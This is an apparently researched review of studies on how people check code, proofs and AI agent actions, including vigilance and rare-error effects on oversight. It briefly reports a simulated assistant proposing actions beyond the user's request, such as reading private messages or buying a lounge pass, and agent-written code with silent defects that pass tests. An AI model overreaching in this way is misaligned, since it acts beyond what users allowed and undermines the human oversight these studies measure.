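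In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review changes to a text editor. Some of the mistakes the researchers had added to the code were *delocalised defects*, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several parts of the code.

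In one example, a function that moves a column takes the old position as its first argument and the new position as its second. A call to that function in a different file passes the new position first. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, and the mistake appears only when a reviewer compares the two. The call is a single step, and it is wrong because it doesn't match the definition it depends on.

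Of the 50 reviewers, 76 per cent found this swap in a change that displayed 31 lines of code. A larger change displayed 490 lines and contained two swaps of the same kind. Only 32 to 40 per cent of reviewers found each of those, depending on the swap and on whether the larger change came second or third. Reviewers always saw the small change first, which could have helped them find its swap, although the results were similar for the second and third reviews.

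Reviewers had both halves of every swap on the page, but that context was not enough. They also had to notice that two distant lines belonged together. An isolated check could work better here if whoever prepares it puts the definition right next to the call.

Delocalised defects were not always harder to find than others. In the small change, reviewers found the swap more often than the two local mistakes, which they found about half the time. In the 490-line change, they found about 35 per cent of each kind. In a third change, with more complicated logic, they found 21 per cent of the delocalised defects and 41 per cent of the rest. These rates are calculated from the averages in the paper, and the defects also differed in other ways. The distance between the pieces and how obvious their connection is may matter more than whether a defect involves two places or one.

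Memory seems to help a little in finding delocalised defects. Forty-five of the reviewers took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect) but were no better at finding the others (−0.01). Even people with high scores often missed delocalised defects. Time spent on the reviews was a stronger predictor.

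Baum and colleagues also tested whether showing related parts of a change next to each other helps reviewers. The 18 reviewers who saw one good and one poor ordering with each file kept together found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good ordering and 5.5 with the poor one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and in another comparison the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction. The idea is sensible, but the experiment was too small to show whether it works.

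### Short code that people misread

Code can also mislead readers when everything they need is on a few lines. This fragment is in C, and r starts at 0:

```
if (a > 0)
    if (b > 0) r = 1;
else r = 2;
```

In C, "else" belongs to the nearest "if" above it however the line is indented, so when a is 5 and b is −1, the computer sets r to 2. But the layout suggests that "else" goes with the first "if". Since a is positive, the reader would skip the last line and leave r at 0. The 2024 study *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* uses a pattern of this kind to introduce *atoms of confusion*, short pieces of code that are unambiguous to a computer but that programmers tend to misread.

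Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "atom of confusion" in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*. They collected candidate patterns from code known to be confusing and had 73 people work out by hand what short snippets would do. Some versions contained a candidate pattern and others did the same thing more clearly, so differences in the answers came from how the code was written. According to *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), 43 people in a second experiment with longer programs also made more mistakes on the confusing versions.

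Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the test in Java with 132 computer science students. Seven of the 14 patterns they tried made mistakes between 2.7 and 56 times more likely, a range too wide for an average to be of much use. The other seven did not have a comparable effect. Professionals may well do better than students.

These experiments come close to testing an isolated step. The snippet contains all the values the reader needs, and running it shows the correct answer with certainty. The error is in the warrant, because the reader applies a wrong rule about what the code means. But participants had to work out the result themselves, whereas in a local check they would accept or reject someone else's result.

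Such patterns are common in real programs. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found one of 15 known types every 23 lines, on average, in 14 large C and C++ projects. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that bug fixes are 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove one of these patterns. That does not prove that the patterns caused the bugs, because careless code may contain more of both. Many programmers recognise the patterns as confusing, but *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports that they are often reluctant to rewrite working code.

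### Checking code that an AI agent wrote

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, now write much of the code that people have to review. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, finds that in 41 per cent of cases the agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that users saved to their projects. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

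*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch such bugs. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used an agent to write six short functions. Two of the six contained a *silent defect*, a bug that broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it with their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements whenever they liked.

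They corrected 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The researchers reviewed the recordings to see how far each check had got.

| How far participants got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
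| Corrected it | 26 |

(Participants corrected two more defects by other routes.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. For example, one function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. It gives the right total for ordinary charges, but a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the defect because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to connect a line of code with a requirement written somewhere else.

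The drop from 35 to 30 is the result most relevant to local checks. In those five cases, one in seven, participants had produced evidence that the code was wrong but did not realise what it meant. The numbers are small and the participants had other things to attend to, so one in seven is not a reliable error rate. But these cases show that directing a person to the right evidence will not always be enough for them to recognise an error.

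Confidence was a poor warning sign. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to correct the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they did not, but the longer time includes repairing the code, so part of the difference is a result of finding the defect rather than a cause.

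Success also varied with the task and the person. People corrected the defect in 75 per cent of attempts at the refund task and 8 per cent of attempts at the hardest one. The six beginners corrected 17 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks concerned the actual requirements, and they understood the results better. Practice with the format may also have helped.

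Dissanayake and colleagues tested people on whole functions of modest length, with planted defects. A judge given only the line that handles refunds would have less to search, but someone would first have to know that refunds were the problem.

### Naming the step where an agent's run went wrong

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, and researchers who study these failures ask annotators to name the step that caused each one. This adds a causal question to localisation, since annotators have to judge both that a step was wrong and that the run would probably have succeeded if that step had been right.

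For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently marked the critical step in each failed run. On one collection of runs they agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (similar to Cohen's kappa, but allows more than two annotators). They also annotated 110 runs from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of longer programming tasks, and in 24 of them all three chose different steps. The researchers dropped those 24 and reported a kappa of 0.67 for the remaining 86, so agreement on all 110 must have been lower.

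That result cannot be compared directly with the 53 per cent of rejected proofs in which two mathematicians named the same faulty step, because three annotators form three pairs and so at least two of them are more likely to agree. Even so, the annotators had no majority answer for more than a fifth of the programming runs.

Other studies report higher agreement or none at all, often because of how they collected the labels. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people reviewed each of 1,184 failed coding-agent runs, and their kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels. But both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, so they could agree by leaving it unchanged. The researchers used drafts because they considered purely manual annotation too expensive for the full collection of more than 63,000 steps.

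*SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, also had a model suggest where the error might be. Only one person labelled each run, so agreement can't be measured. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts split the runs and settled uncertain cases by discussion, which may produce better labels but hides how often they disagreed at first. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten annotators marked the root cause of failures in agents that operate a computer. The paper reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88, but only for whether a run succeeded, which is much easier to judge.

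AI judges also differ on these runs. *ReCast* (2026) had three leading models name the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers matched in 766 runs, and two out of three matched in another 346. The remaining 384, about a quarter, went to people for review.

As with proofs, annotators sometimes disagree about whether to mark a mistake or its first visible effect. Suppose an agent searches for the wrong company, receives accurate figures about it and puts them in a report. The wrong figures first appear in the search result, but that result correctly answers a bad query. Under the rule in *SearchAuditor*, annotators blame the query if it was wrong, and otherwise the first decision that misused the search result.

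People who follow the same rule can label the same step as the cause of a failure and still be wrong. Someone could test the label by correcting the step, letting the agent continue from there and seeing whether the run succeeds. This would take several attempts, because the agent can fail again for an unrelated reason.

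## Unstated reasons: how students and mathematicians check a line of proof

A checker who has found every earlier line that a step depends on still has to work out why those lines support the conclusion. Proofs often leave this reason, or warrant, unstated because stating every warrant would make them too long to read.

### When the obvious rule is false

Here is a short argument that the square root of n grows beyond every limit as n grows.

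1. If a and b are positive and a is less than b, then √a is less than √b.
2. Since n is less than n + 1, √n is always less than √(n + 1).
3. So √n eventually exceeds any given number.

Lines 2 and 3 are both true. For example, √n exceeds a million once n exceeds a trillion. But line 2 shows only that the sequence always increases, and a sequence can increase forever and still stay below a fixed limit, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on stay below 1.

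Someone who tests line 3 by trying larger and larger values of n will find nothing wrong, because the conclusion is true. To find the fault, the checker has to state the missing rule ("whatever always increases grows beyond every limit") and try it on a different sequence. Line 5 of the proof about multiples of 3 also has a "therefore" with no reason given, but its missing rule is true.

Lara Alcock and Keith Weber tested this kind of judgement in 2005, using a flawed proof from real analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits. Six of thirteen mathematics students rejected the proof, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting only verdicts would give a detection rate of 46 per cent, three times the share of students who could say what was wrong. Weber concludes from the experiment that most students do not work out and check warrants when they judge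 a proof.

The students' trouble probably doesn't come from misunderstanding what a proof is. Inglis and Alcock describe a later study in which few successful undergraduates thought that a list of examples could be a proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments.

### Eight students and an interviewer

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight students who were a few weeks into a university course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments, all written by earlier students, for the theorem that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is. In the order the students saw them, they were:

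- a muddled argument that treats odd and even numbers separately and gets the algebra wrong;
- a correct proof, which shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² isn't either;
- the short argument that divided Weber's mathematicians, which goes from n·n = 3x straight to "3 divides n";
- an argument that states near the start that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it was supposed to prove.

The students read the arguments one at a time, talking to the interviewer, and then reread them all. Selden and Selden recorded a verdict at the start and end of each reading, which gives 32 verdicts each time.

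| Verdicts, out of 32 | First reading, start | First reading, end | Second reading, start | Second reading, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

At first, 15 of the students' 23 definite verdicts were right, or 65 per cent. Selden and Selden remark that the students would have done about as well by chance, but they count "unsure" as a failure, which brings the share of correct verdicts below half. By the end, all eight students accepted the correct proof, and they rejected the flawed arguments in 18 of 24 cases. These results are more informative than the final score of 81 per cent, because a student who rejected all four arguments would have scored 75 per cent.

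Most of the improvement came from doubts that the students resolved correctly. Correct verdicts rose by eleven, but wrong ones fell only from eight to six, and all of those wrong verdicts, at the start and at the end, were false acceptances. (The interviewer did not allow "unsure" as a final answer. Guessing would have turned about half of the nine unsure verdicts into correct ones, so it cannot explain the whole gain.)

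The interviewer, who was also the students' teacher, answered general questions about how mathematicians write proofs and kept asking the students about their reasoning, but never told them whether an argument worked. One student, KC, at first thought the fourth argument was a proof. The interviewer asked about a comparison KC had drawn, then whether her rewritten version was good enough, then whether she had finished. KC was silent for about half a minute, then said, "I don't think that's a proof." The interviewer asked only afterwards where the number m in the argument had come from, which drew attention to the faulty line.

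The questions seem to have helped KC by keeping her reading, not by showing her the fault. It is harder to say whether questions help in general, because no comparison group read the arguments twice without being questioned. By the second reading, the students had also seen all four arguments and had some practice. The interviewer knew the answers, so her persistence may sometimes have been a hint.

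Still, asking a checker why a step follows before recording the verdict would take little effort, and these interviews suggest that it would help people who are unsure. The interviews are weaker evidence about debate, because a debater asks questions to win and can press a judge as hard about a sound step as about a faulty one. Only one of the four arguments was a correct proof, so the interviews cannot show how often such pressure would turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

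The students mostly noticed errors of detail and overlooked problems with the structure. The odd-number half of the first argument contains four mistakes, but they don't matter because that half only ends up repeating its own assumption. Most students spent a long time trying to decipher it. One spent 15 minutes on the first argument and then wrongly accepted it, objecting only to a small problem of notation. Another said she "liked" the fourth argument and could see it better than the others. That argument proves the converse of the theorem (that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is). Only two students recognised this, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview.

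### Looking back at the previous line

Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians, and recorded their eye movements as they read. Participants had no time limit.

| Argument | Accepted by students (of 18) | Accepted by mathematicians (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd and even cases, with wrong algebra | 9 | 0 |
| 2. Correct proof, awkwardly written | 11 | 7 |
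| 3. Missing rule about primes | 4 | 5 |
| 4. Assumes its conclusion | 11 | 0 |
| 5. Integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | 11 | 6 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of a certain kind, with one false line | 8 | 0 |

Inglis and Alcock regard arguments 1, 4 and 6 as clearly mistaken and the other three as open to dispute. The mathematicians accepted none of the clearly mistaken arguments in 36 readings, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 readings. The mathematicians' perfect record covers only three short arguments at undergraduate level. They accepted the disputed arguments in 18 of 36 readings.

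The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so the mathematicians did not succeed by taking longer. Students spent 55 per cent of their time looking at formulas, and mathematicians spent 45 per cent. The words between the formulas usually express the logic. Mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another 79 times per argument on average, compared with 53 times for students. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

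Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants. They tested this on argument 6 by counting how often a reader went from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed a warrant than where it did not, and students only 5.0 more times. This fits the idea but supports it only weakly. Six of the pairs of lines needed a warrant and only two did not, and the counts appear to be totals, so anyone who looks back more often in general would show a bigger difference, even if they were not looking for warrants. The result was also only just significant (p = 0.046).

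One of their suggestions is to state more warrants explicitly, so that readers only have to judge them. Argument 6 shows that this may not be enough. Its faulty rule is written out in full: if a number is one more than a multiple of 4, then so is at least one of its prime factors. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. Readers can find this counterexample without the rest of the proof, yet 8 of the 18 students accepted the argument. The students did about as badly on the other two clearly mistaken arguments, although comparing three different arguments doesn't properly test the suggestion.

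Mathematicians also describe reading a proof in blocks and asking whether the blocks fit together. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, by Weber and Mejia-Ramos, lists this as one of three general strategies, along with reading line by line and relying on other mathematicians who have read the proof. Several of the eight mathematicians Weber studied said they first get an overview and then check the details.

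The eye movements do not support that description. On average, the mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line, which is far too late for an initial skim. One told Inglis and Alcock that she normally scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements did not show this. Perhaps the arguments were too short to need an overview. Reading in blocks may matter more for long proofs, where a reader might notice a missing case that no single line reveals. People who see only isolated steps cannot read in blocks.

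### Which gaps are acceptable

Two experts may disagree about a step because at least one of them made a mistake, or because they have different standards for how much a writer can leave out. Only a mistake counts against an expert's accuracy.

Weber's interviews explain the split over the argument with the missing rule about primes. All eight of his mathematicians noticed the rule that fills the gap, but they were troubled by whether a student on an introductory course was entitled to use it. One rejected the argument, reasoning that nobody would set the exercise if the class already knew the rule, so the student must have skipped the real work. Another thought the argument was correct in itself, but said that students could not use the rule until they had proved it. A third would not decide without knowing what the class had covered. They disagreed about what the student could assume, not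 about the mathematics, so it would be wrong to count either side's verdict as an error.

The fourth argument shows how much these standards depend on the surroundings of a step. In the version that Weber prints, it reads, slightly reworded:

1. Let n be a positive whole number such that n² is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some positive whole number m.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This splits into 3m times 3m, so n is a multiple of 3.

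Line 2 makes the same inference as the disputed step in the third argument. It takes us from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n", and the same rule about primes justifies it. A checker who knew the rule and saw each line separately could pass all four. Yet all eight mathematicians rejected the argument. One of them did so on reaching line 2, because "you're assuming the conclusion". (The copy used by Selden and Selden ends by concluding that m, not n, is a multiple of 3. That is false when n is 3 and m is 1, but the objection to line 2 does not depend on it.)

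The mathematicians were judging whether the student had proved anything, and a student who writes line 2 so early probably has not understood the task. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true could reasonably accept the line. A checker who saw only the step that the two arguments share would give it the same verdict in both, whatever standard they used.

Why the mathematicians split evenly over the fifth argument is less clear. The usual formula for the integral of a power of x fails for 1/x because it involves dividing by zero. The argument avoids this by adjusting the constant in the formula and letting the power approach −1, which gives the correct answer, ln x. But the last step assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is true here but not for all functions. The argument also relies on "properties of e" without defining e. One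 mathematician thought it "probably valid" but worried about how many assumptions were unstated. Another expected the method to work but could not tell which definitions it started from.

Those comments seem to reflect different standards. However, mathematicians seldom gave reasons for accepting an argument, so some of the six who accepted this one may have missed the assumptions. Inglis and Alcock suggest testing this with a short conversation, which should produce agreement if one side has overlooked something, whereas people with different standards could still disagree when they know all the facts.

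Some of the disagreement was about style. One mathematician rejected the second argument, a correct proof, because its parts were in the wrong order and poorly explained. A grader could fairly reject it for those reasons, but if the question is whether the conclusion follows, this is a false rejection.

Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by telling checkers which results they may take for granted and by recording the reason for each verdict. Otherwise, disagreements about standards can be mistaken for checking errors. Such disagreements may explain some of the cases in which two experts named different faulty steps in the same machine-written proof.

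### Accepting a step after a few examples

Weber's study is also a rare record of how experts judge individual steps within an argument. The mathematicians thought aloud as they each read up to eight arguments, some at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Together they judged 225 claims. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then found a reason to accept each one.

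Those reasons were often less rigorous than the proofs being checked. The mathematicians worked out something close to a proof of the claim in 15 of the 77 cases, gave an informal argument in 33, and relied on examples in 19. One claim was that if a is even, 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. A mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true because 3^a is a power of 9 when a is even, and every power of 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8.

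The same method could easily have failed on the false rule in argument 6. The numbers 5, 13 and 17 fit that rule but 9 and 21 do not, so a single example exposes the fault only if the checker happens to try a number that breaks the rule. All 20 mathematicians in the two studies rejected argument 6, so they did not rely on one lucky example there. Weber thinks they may see how to turn an example into a general proof, or may settle for a high probability that the line is right, but he cannot tell which from his data.

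Checkers can also choose an unsuitable example when they forget the context. One mathematician tested a claim with the number 8, although an earlier line had limited the claim to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The mistake did no harm because the claim also holds for 8.

The 122 silent acceptances are hard to interpret because a recording of someone thinking aloud cannot show whether a silent reader actively agreed with a line or only read it passively. Selden and Selden distinguish the two, and would call passive reading an error even if the line is correct, because the reader has not tested it. A high score on sound steps is therefore poor evidence that a person is checking them, and researchers have to include faulty steps to find out.

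### Trust in the author

Selden and Selden write that mathematicians try to judge a proof independently of who wrote it, but six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said that when a step looked doubtful, they would be quicker to assume a mistake if a student had written it, and would work harder to find the justification if a colleague had.

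This is not unreasonable. Students make more mistakes than professional mathematicians, so a strange-looking step in a student's proof is more likely to be wrong. But it means the same step can get a different verdict depending on whose name is on the proof.

Some mathematicians do not check published proofs. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine successful researchers about how they read their colleagues' proofs. Six said they sometimes read to find out whether a proof is correct, though some of them may have had refereeing in mind. Two said they generally assume a published proof is right. All nine read proofs for ideas they could use in their own work.

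A proof's appearance can also mislead readers. Weber describes a study by Martin and Harel in which trainee elementary school teachers would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and reject valid proofs written as paragraphs.

None of these readers was judging machine-written proofs, so the studies do not show whether people would trust a language model as much as they trust a colleague. They would have less reason to, because a colleague's record shows what kind of mistake to expect, and a model can write like an expert whether or not the step is sound. Treating every model like a weak student would also be a mistake, because a reader who dismisses each unfamiliar step as nonsense will reject sound proofs that use new ideas.

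A company's confidence in its own model's proof is not a reliable guide either. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems, written by leading experts to test whether AI can produce proofs that specialists can check. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI published attempts at all ten and, after expert feedback, considered at least five likely to be correct. OpenAI had earlier been confident in one attempt that experts then judged incorrect.

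### The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

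A sign error differs from a bad warrant in that the writer may have used the right rule but written a plus instead of a minus. A reader can often catch this by redoing the line, without guessing at an unstated reason. But if the correct sign depends on a convention from an earlier page, a reader who sees only that line may have no way to tell whether the sign is right.

The two dependent manuscripts are examples of accumulation errors across whole papers, because their steps may well have followed correctly from the faulty construction. Only someone who checked the first manuscript or compared the papers could have found the problem.

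The withdrawal would be evidence about human checking if a person had found the error by reading the proof, but another model or a piece of software could have found it. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, corrects errors when it finds them and withdraws papers it cannot repair, but we cannot tell from that policy who or what found this error.

The three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts do not give an error rate of 0.4 per cent, because they include only faults that came to light within a day and could not be repaired. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. Some of the changes repaired proofs or corrected statements. Others made assumptions and dependencies clearer, and may have filled gaps that some mathematicians would have accepted.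 Estimating an error rate from such a list requires separating these two kinds of change.

Finding the remaining errors will take readers with the right knowledge, who may not volunteer. A group of professional mathematicians, formed to protect mathematics from AI, responded to the release by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, shared the statement. Mathematicians read proofs largely for ideas, so a reader who sees little of interest in a machine's proof has little reason to check its signs.

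## Tiredness, time pressure and rare errors

The students and mathematicians in these studies each read a few short arguments. Someone who checked machine-written steps for a living might judge hundreds in a day, nearly all of them correct. If that person began to miss errors, the cause could be any of at least four different effects that are commonly called fatigue.

| Effect | What happens | How an experiment can isolate it |
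|---|---|---|
| Decline over a session | The checker judges later steps less accurately than earlier ones | Give the same steps early to some people and late to others |
| Hurry | The checker spends too little time on each step | Set the time per step at random |
| Low expectation of errors | The checker flags less because errors have been rare | Change the share of faulty steps but not the length of the session |
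| Trust in the source | The checker accepts a step because its author, or an automatic aid, is usually right | Show the same steps after different track records |

A break should help a checker who misses errors because their attention has faded, but not one who misses them because they have learned, correctly, that errors are rare.

### Attention over a long session

Psychologists call the first effect the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research back to N. H. Mackworth's experiments of 1948, in which people watching for occasional brief signals missed more of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline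 markedly. The decline can start early. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that people usually became worse at telling signals from non-signals. Klein and Feltmate describe recent doubts about this finding. One reason for doubt is that a person who stops looking for a while reports neither real signals nor false ones, which in the data resembles a loss of sensitivity combined with more reluctance to respond. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open question.

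Watching for a signal only loosely resembles judging an inference. The signals usually vanish within moments, while a step stays on the page until the checker has finished. Broadbent, a leading figure in this research, concluded in the 1970s that detection does not decline when the signals last. Fewer than 40 of the 138 conditions in the meta-analysis used digits or other symbols, and one of those tasks only required people to spot a blurry zero.

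However, *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* attributes the decline mainly to the strain of attending to something monotonous, not to the difficulty of the task. Checking a stream of similar, mostly sound steps could be just as monotonous.

Tiredness may affect how well people catch some errors more than others. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* cites evidence that noise makes it harder to catch errors of meaning, which readers can find only by combining several words or sentences, but not spelling mistakes. If tiredness has a similar effect, a checker late in the day might still notice that 14·14 is not 195 but miss the conflict between lines 1 and 3 of the proof about d.

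### When errors hardly ever occur

The main evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture and say whether it is there. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of pictures did.

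*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because effects were larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

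A shift like this can do harm even if the checker loses no skill. The checker who flags 80 per cent of faulty steps and 10 per cent of sound ones might become reluctant enough to flag only 2 per cent of sound steps. In the standard signal detection model, that checker would then catch only 53 per cent of faulty steps. Among 1,000 steps of which 20 are faulty, missed errors would rise from 4 to about 9, while false alarms would fall from 98 to about 20. The checker would make far fewer mistakes in total, so the shift is reasonable if both kinds are equally harmful. For someone supervising an AI system, a missed error may be much more harmful than a false alarm.

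The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, since this kept reminding them that targets were rare. People who check proofs seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift goes the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes evidence that people can widen a category as its members become rare. In a proof, this would mean flagging more sound steps as errors.

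Low expectation and fading attention can also overlap. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, changing the share of faulty steps also changes how well people pay attention, so an experiment would have to measure both.

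Step checking is more like visual search than like a vigilance task, because a step, like a picture being searched, stays in view and the person checking it decides when to stop. But in visual search, people often miss a target because they never look at it. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students missed 32 per cent of rare targets under ordinary conditions, and in more than half of those misses they had never looked directly at the target. An isolated step leaves little on the page to overlook, but the checker may still have to search for a counterexample or an unstated rule, and can give up too soon.

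### Speed and position in code review

In older studies of code inspection, in which people read a program closely for errors, inspectors found errors in a smaller share of lines when they read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites one study in which they found errors in 3.7 per cent of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5 per cent at 450 and 0.8 per cent at 750. That works out at roughly six errors an hour at every speed. In another study, the share fell from 1.6 per cent of lines at 50 lines an hour to 0.6 per cent at 200.

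These figures do not prove that speed caused the misses, because inspectors may read clean code faster. Even at the same speed of 150 lines an hour, inspectors in the second study found errors in only 1.2 per cent of lines, a third of the rate in the first.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, ran a controlled experiment on whether a file's position affects how often reviewers find its bugs. They asked 106 developers to review five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last, and swapped the two files for some of the developers. One bug denied customers at membership level 2 a discount that the documentation said they should get. The odds of finding this bug were 64 per cent lower when its file came last. If half of the developers found it in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference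 for the other bug, a missing "break" statement.

Developers also spent less time on the last file, so the experiment cannot separate fading attention from impatience. The whole change was about 250 lines long, too short to show what happens after hours of work.

Records from real projects show a much smaller difference. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 proposed changes on GitHub. Of the files listed first, 56.7 per cent were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of those listed thirtieth. This is a loose measure of missed bugs, since more than half of all files were later involved in a fix. Only large changes have a thirtieth file, so the size of the change could explain part of the difference.

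*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, as one would expect if hurrying causes misses. Developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss it, and the paper recommends balancing workloads to avoid fatigue. But a reviewer's total is a poor measure of how tired they were during a particular review, and busy reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

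### Approving what an AI agent proposes

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, so their users approve one small proposal after another. This routine is much like checking a stream of isolated steps in an argument, although the users judge whether an action is safe and wanted rather than whether a conclusion follows.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this routine by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

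This is the most direct sign that people approve more carelessly as a session goes on, but any of the four effects could be responsible. The session was long, the testers may have wanted to finish, dangerous commands were rare, and the agent's earlier requests had presumably been harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

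People also approve doubtful actions when sessions are short and such actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The whole study took about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40 per cent of the time. The rate falls to 32 per cent without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is arguably harmless and which 30 of the 34 allowed. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

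Yan's experiment also partly tested how people use an automatic aid. For a second group, a model approved eight of the actions itself and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Participants who realised that the model had already removed the safest cases should have become more suspicious of the rest. This group approved 46 per cent of the seven excessive actions, and the difference from the first group could easily be due to chance. A third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that their rules referred back to them. Having rules may have made them feel protected, but the rules also determined which actions they saw.

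Neither experiment varied how reliable the agent or the aid had been, so neither isolates the effect of trust. Of the four effects, over-reliance on a usually correct source therefore has the weakest support from these studies, though it may be the most important as models improve. Several of Weber's mathematicians did say they would give a colleague more benefit of the doubt than a student on a questionable step.

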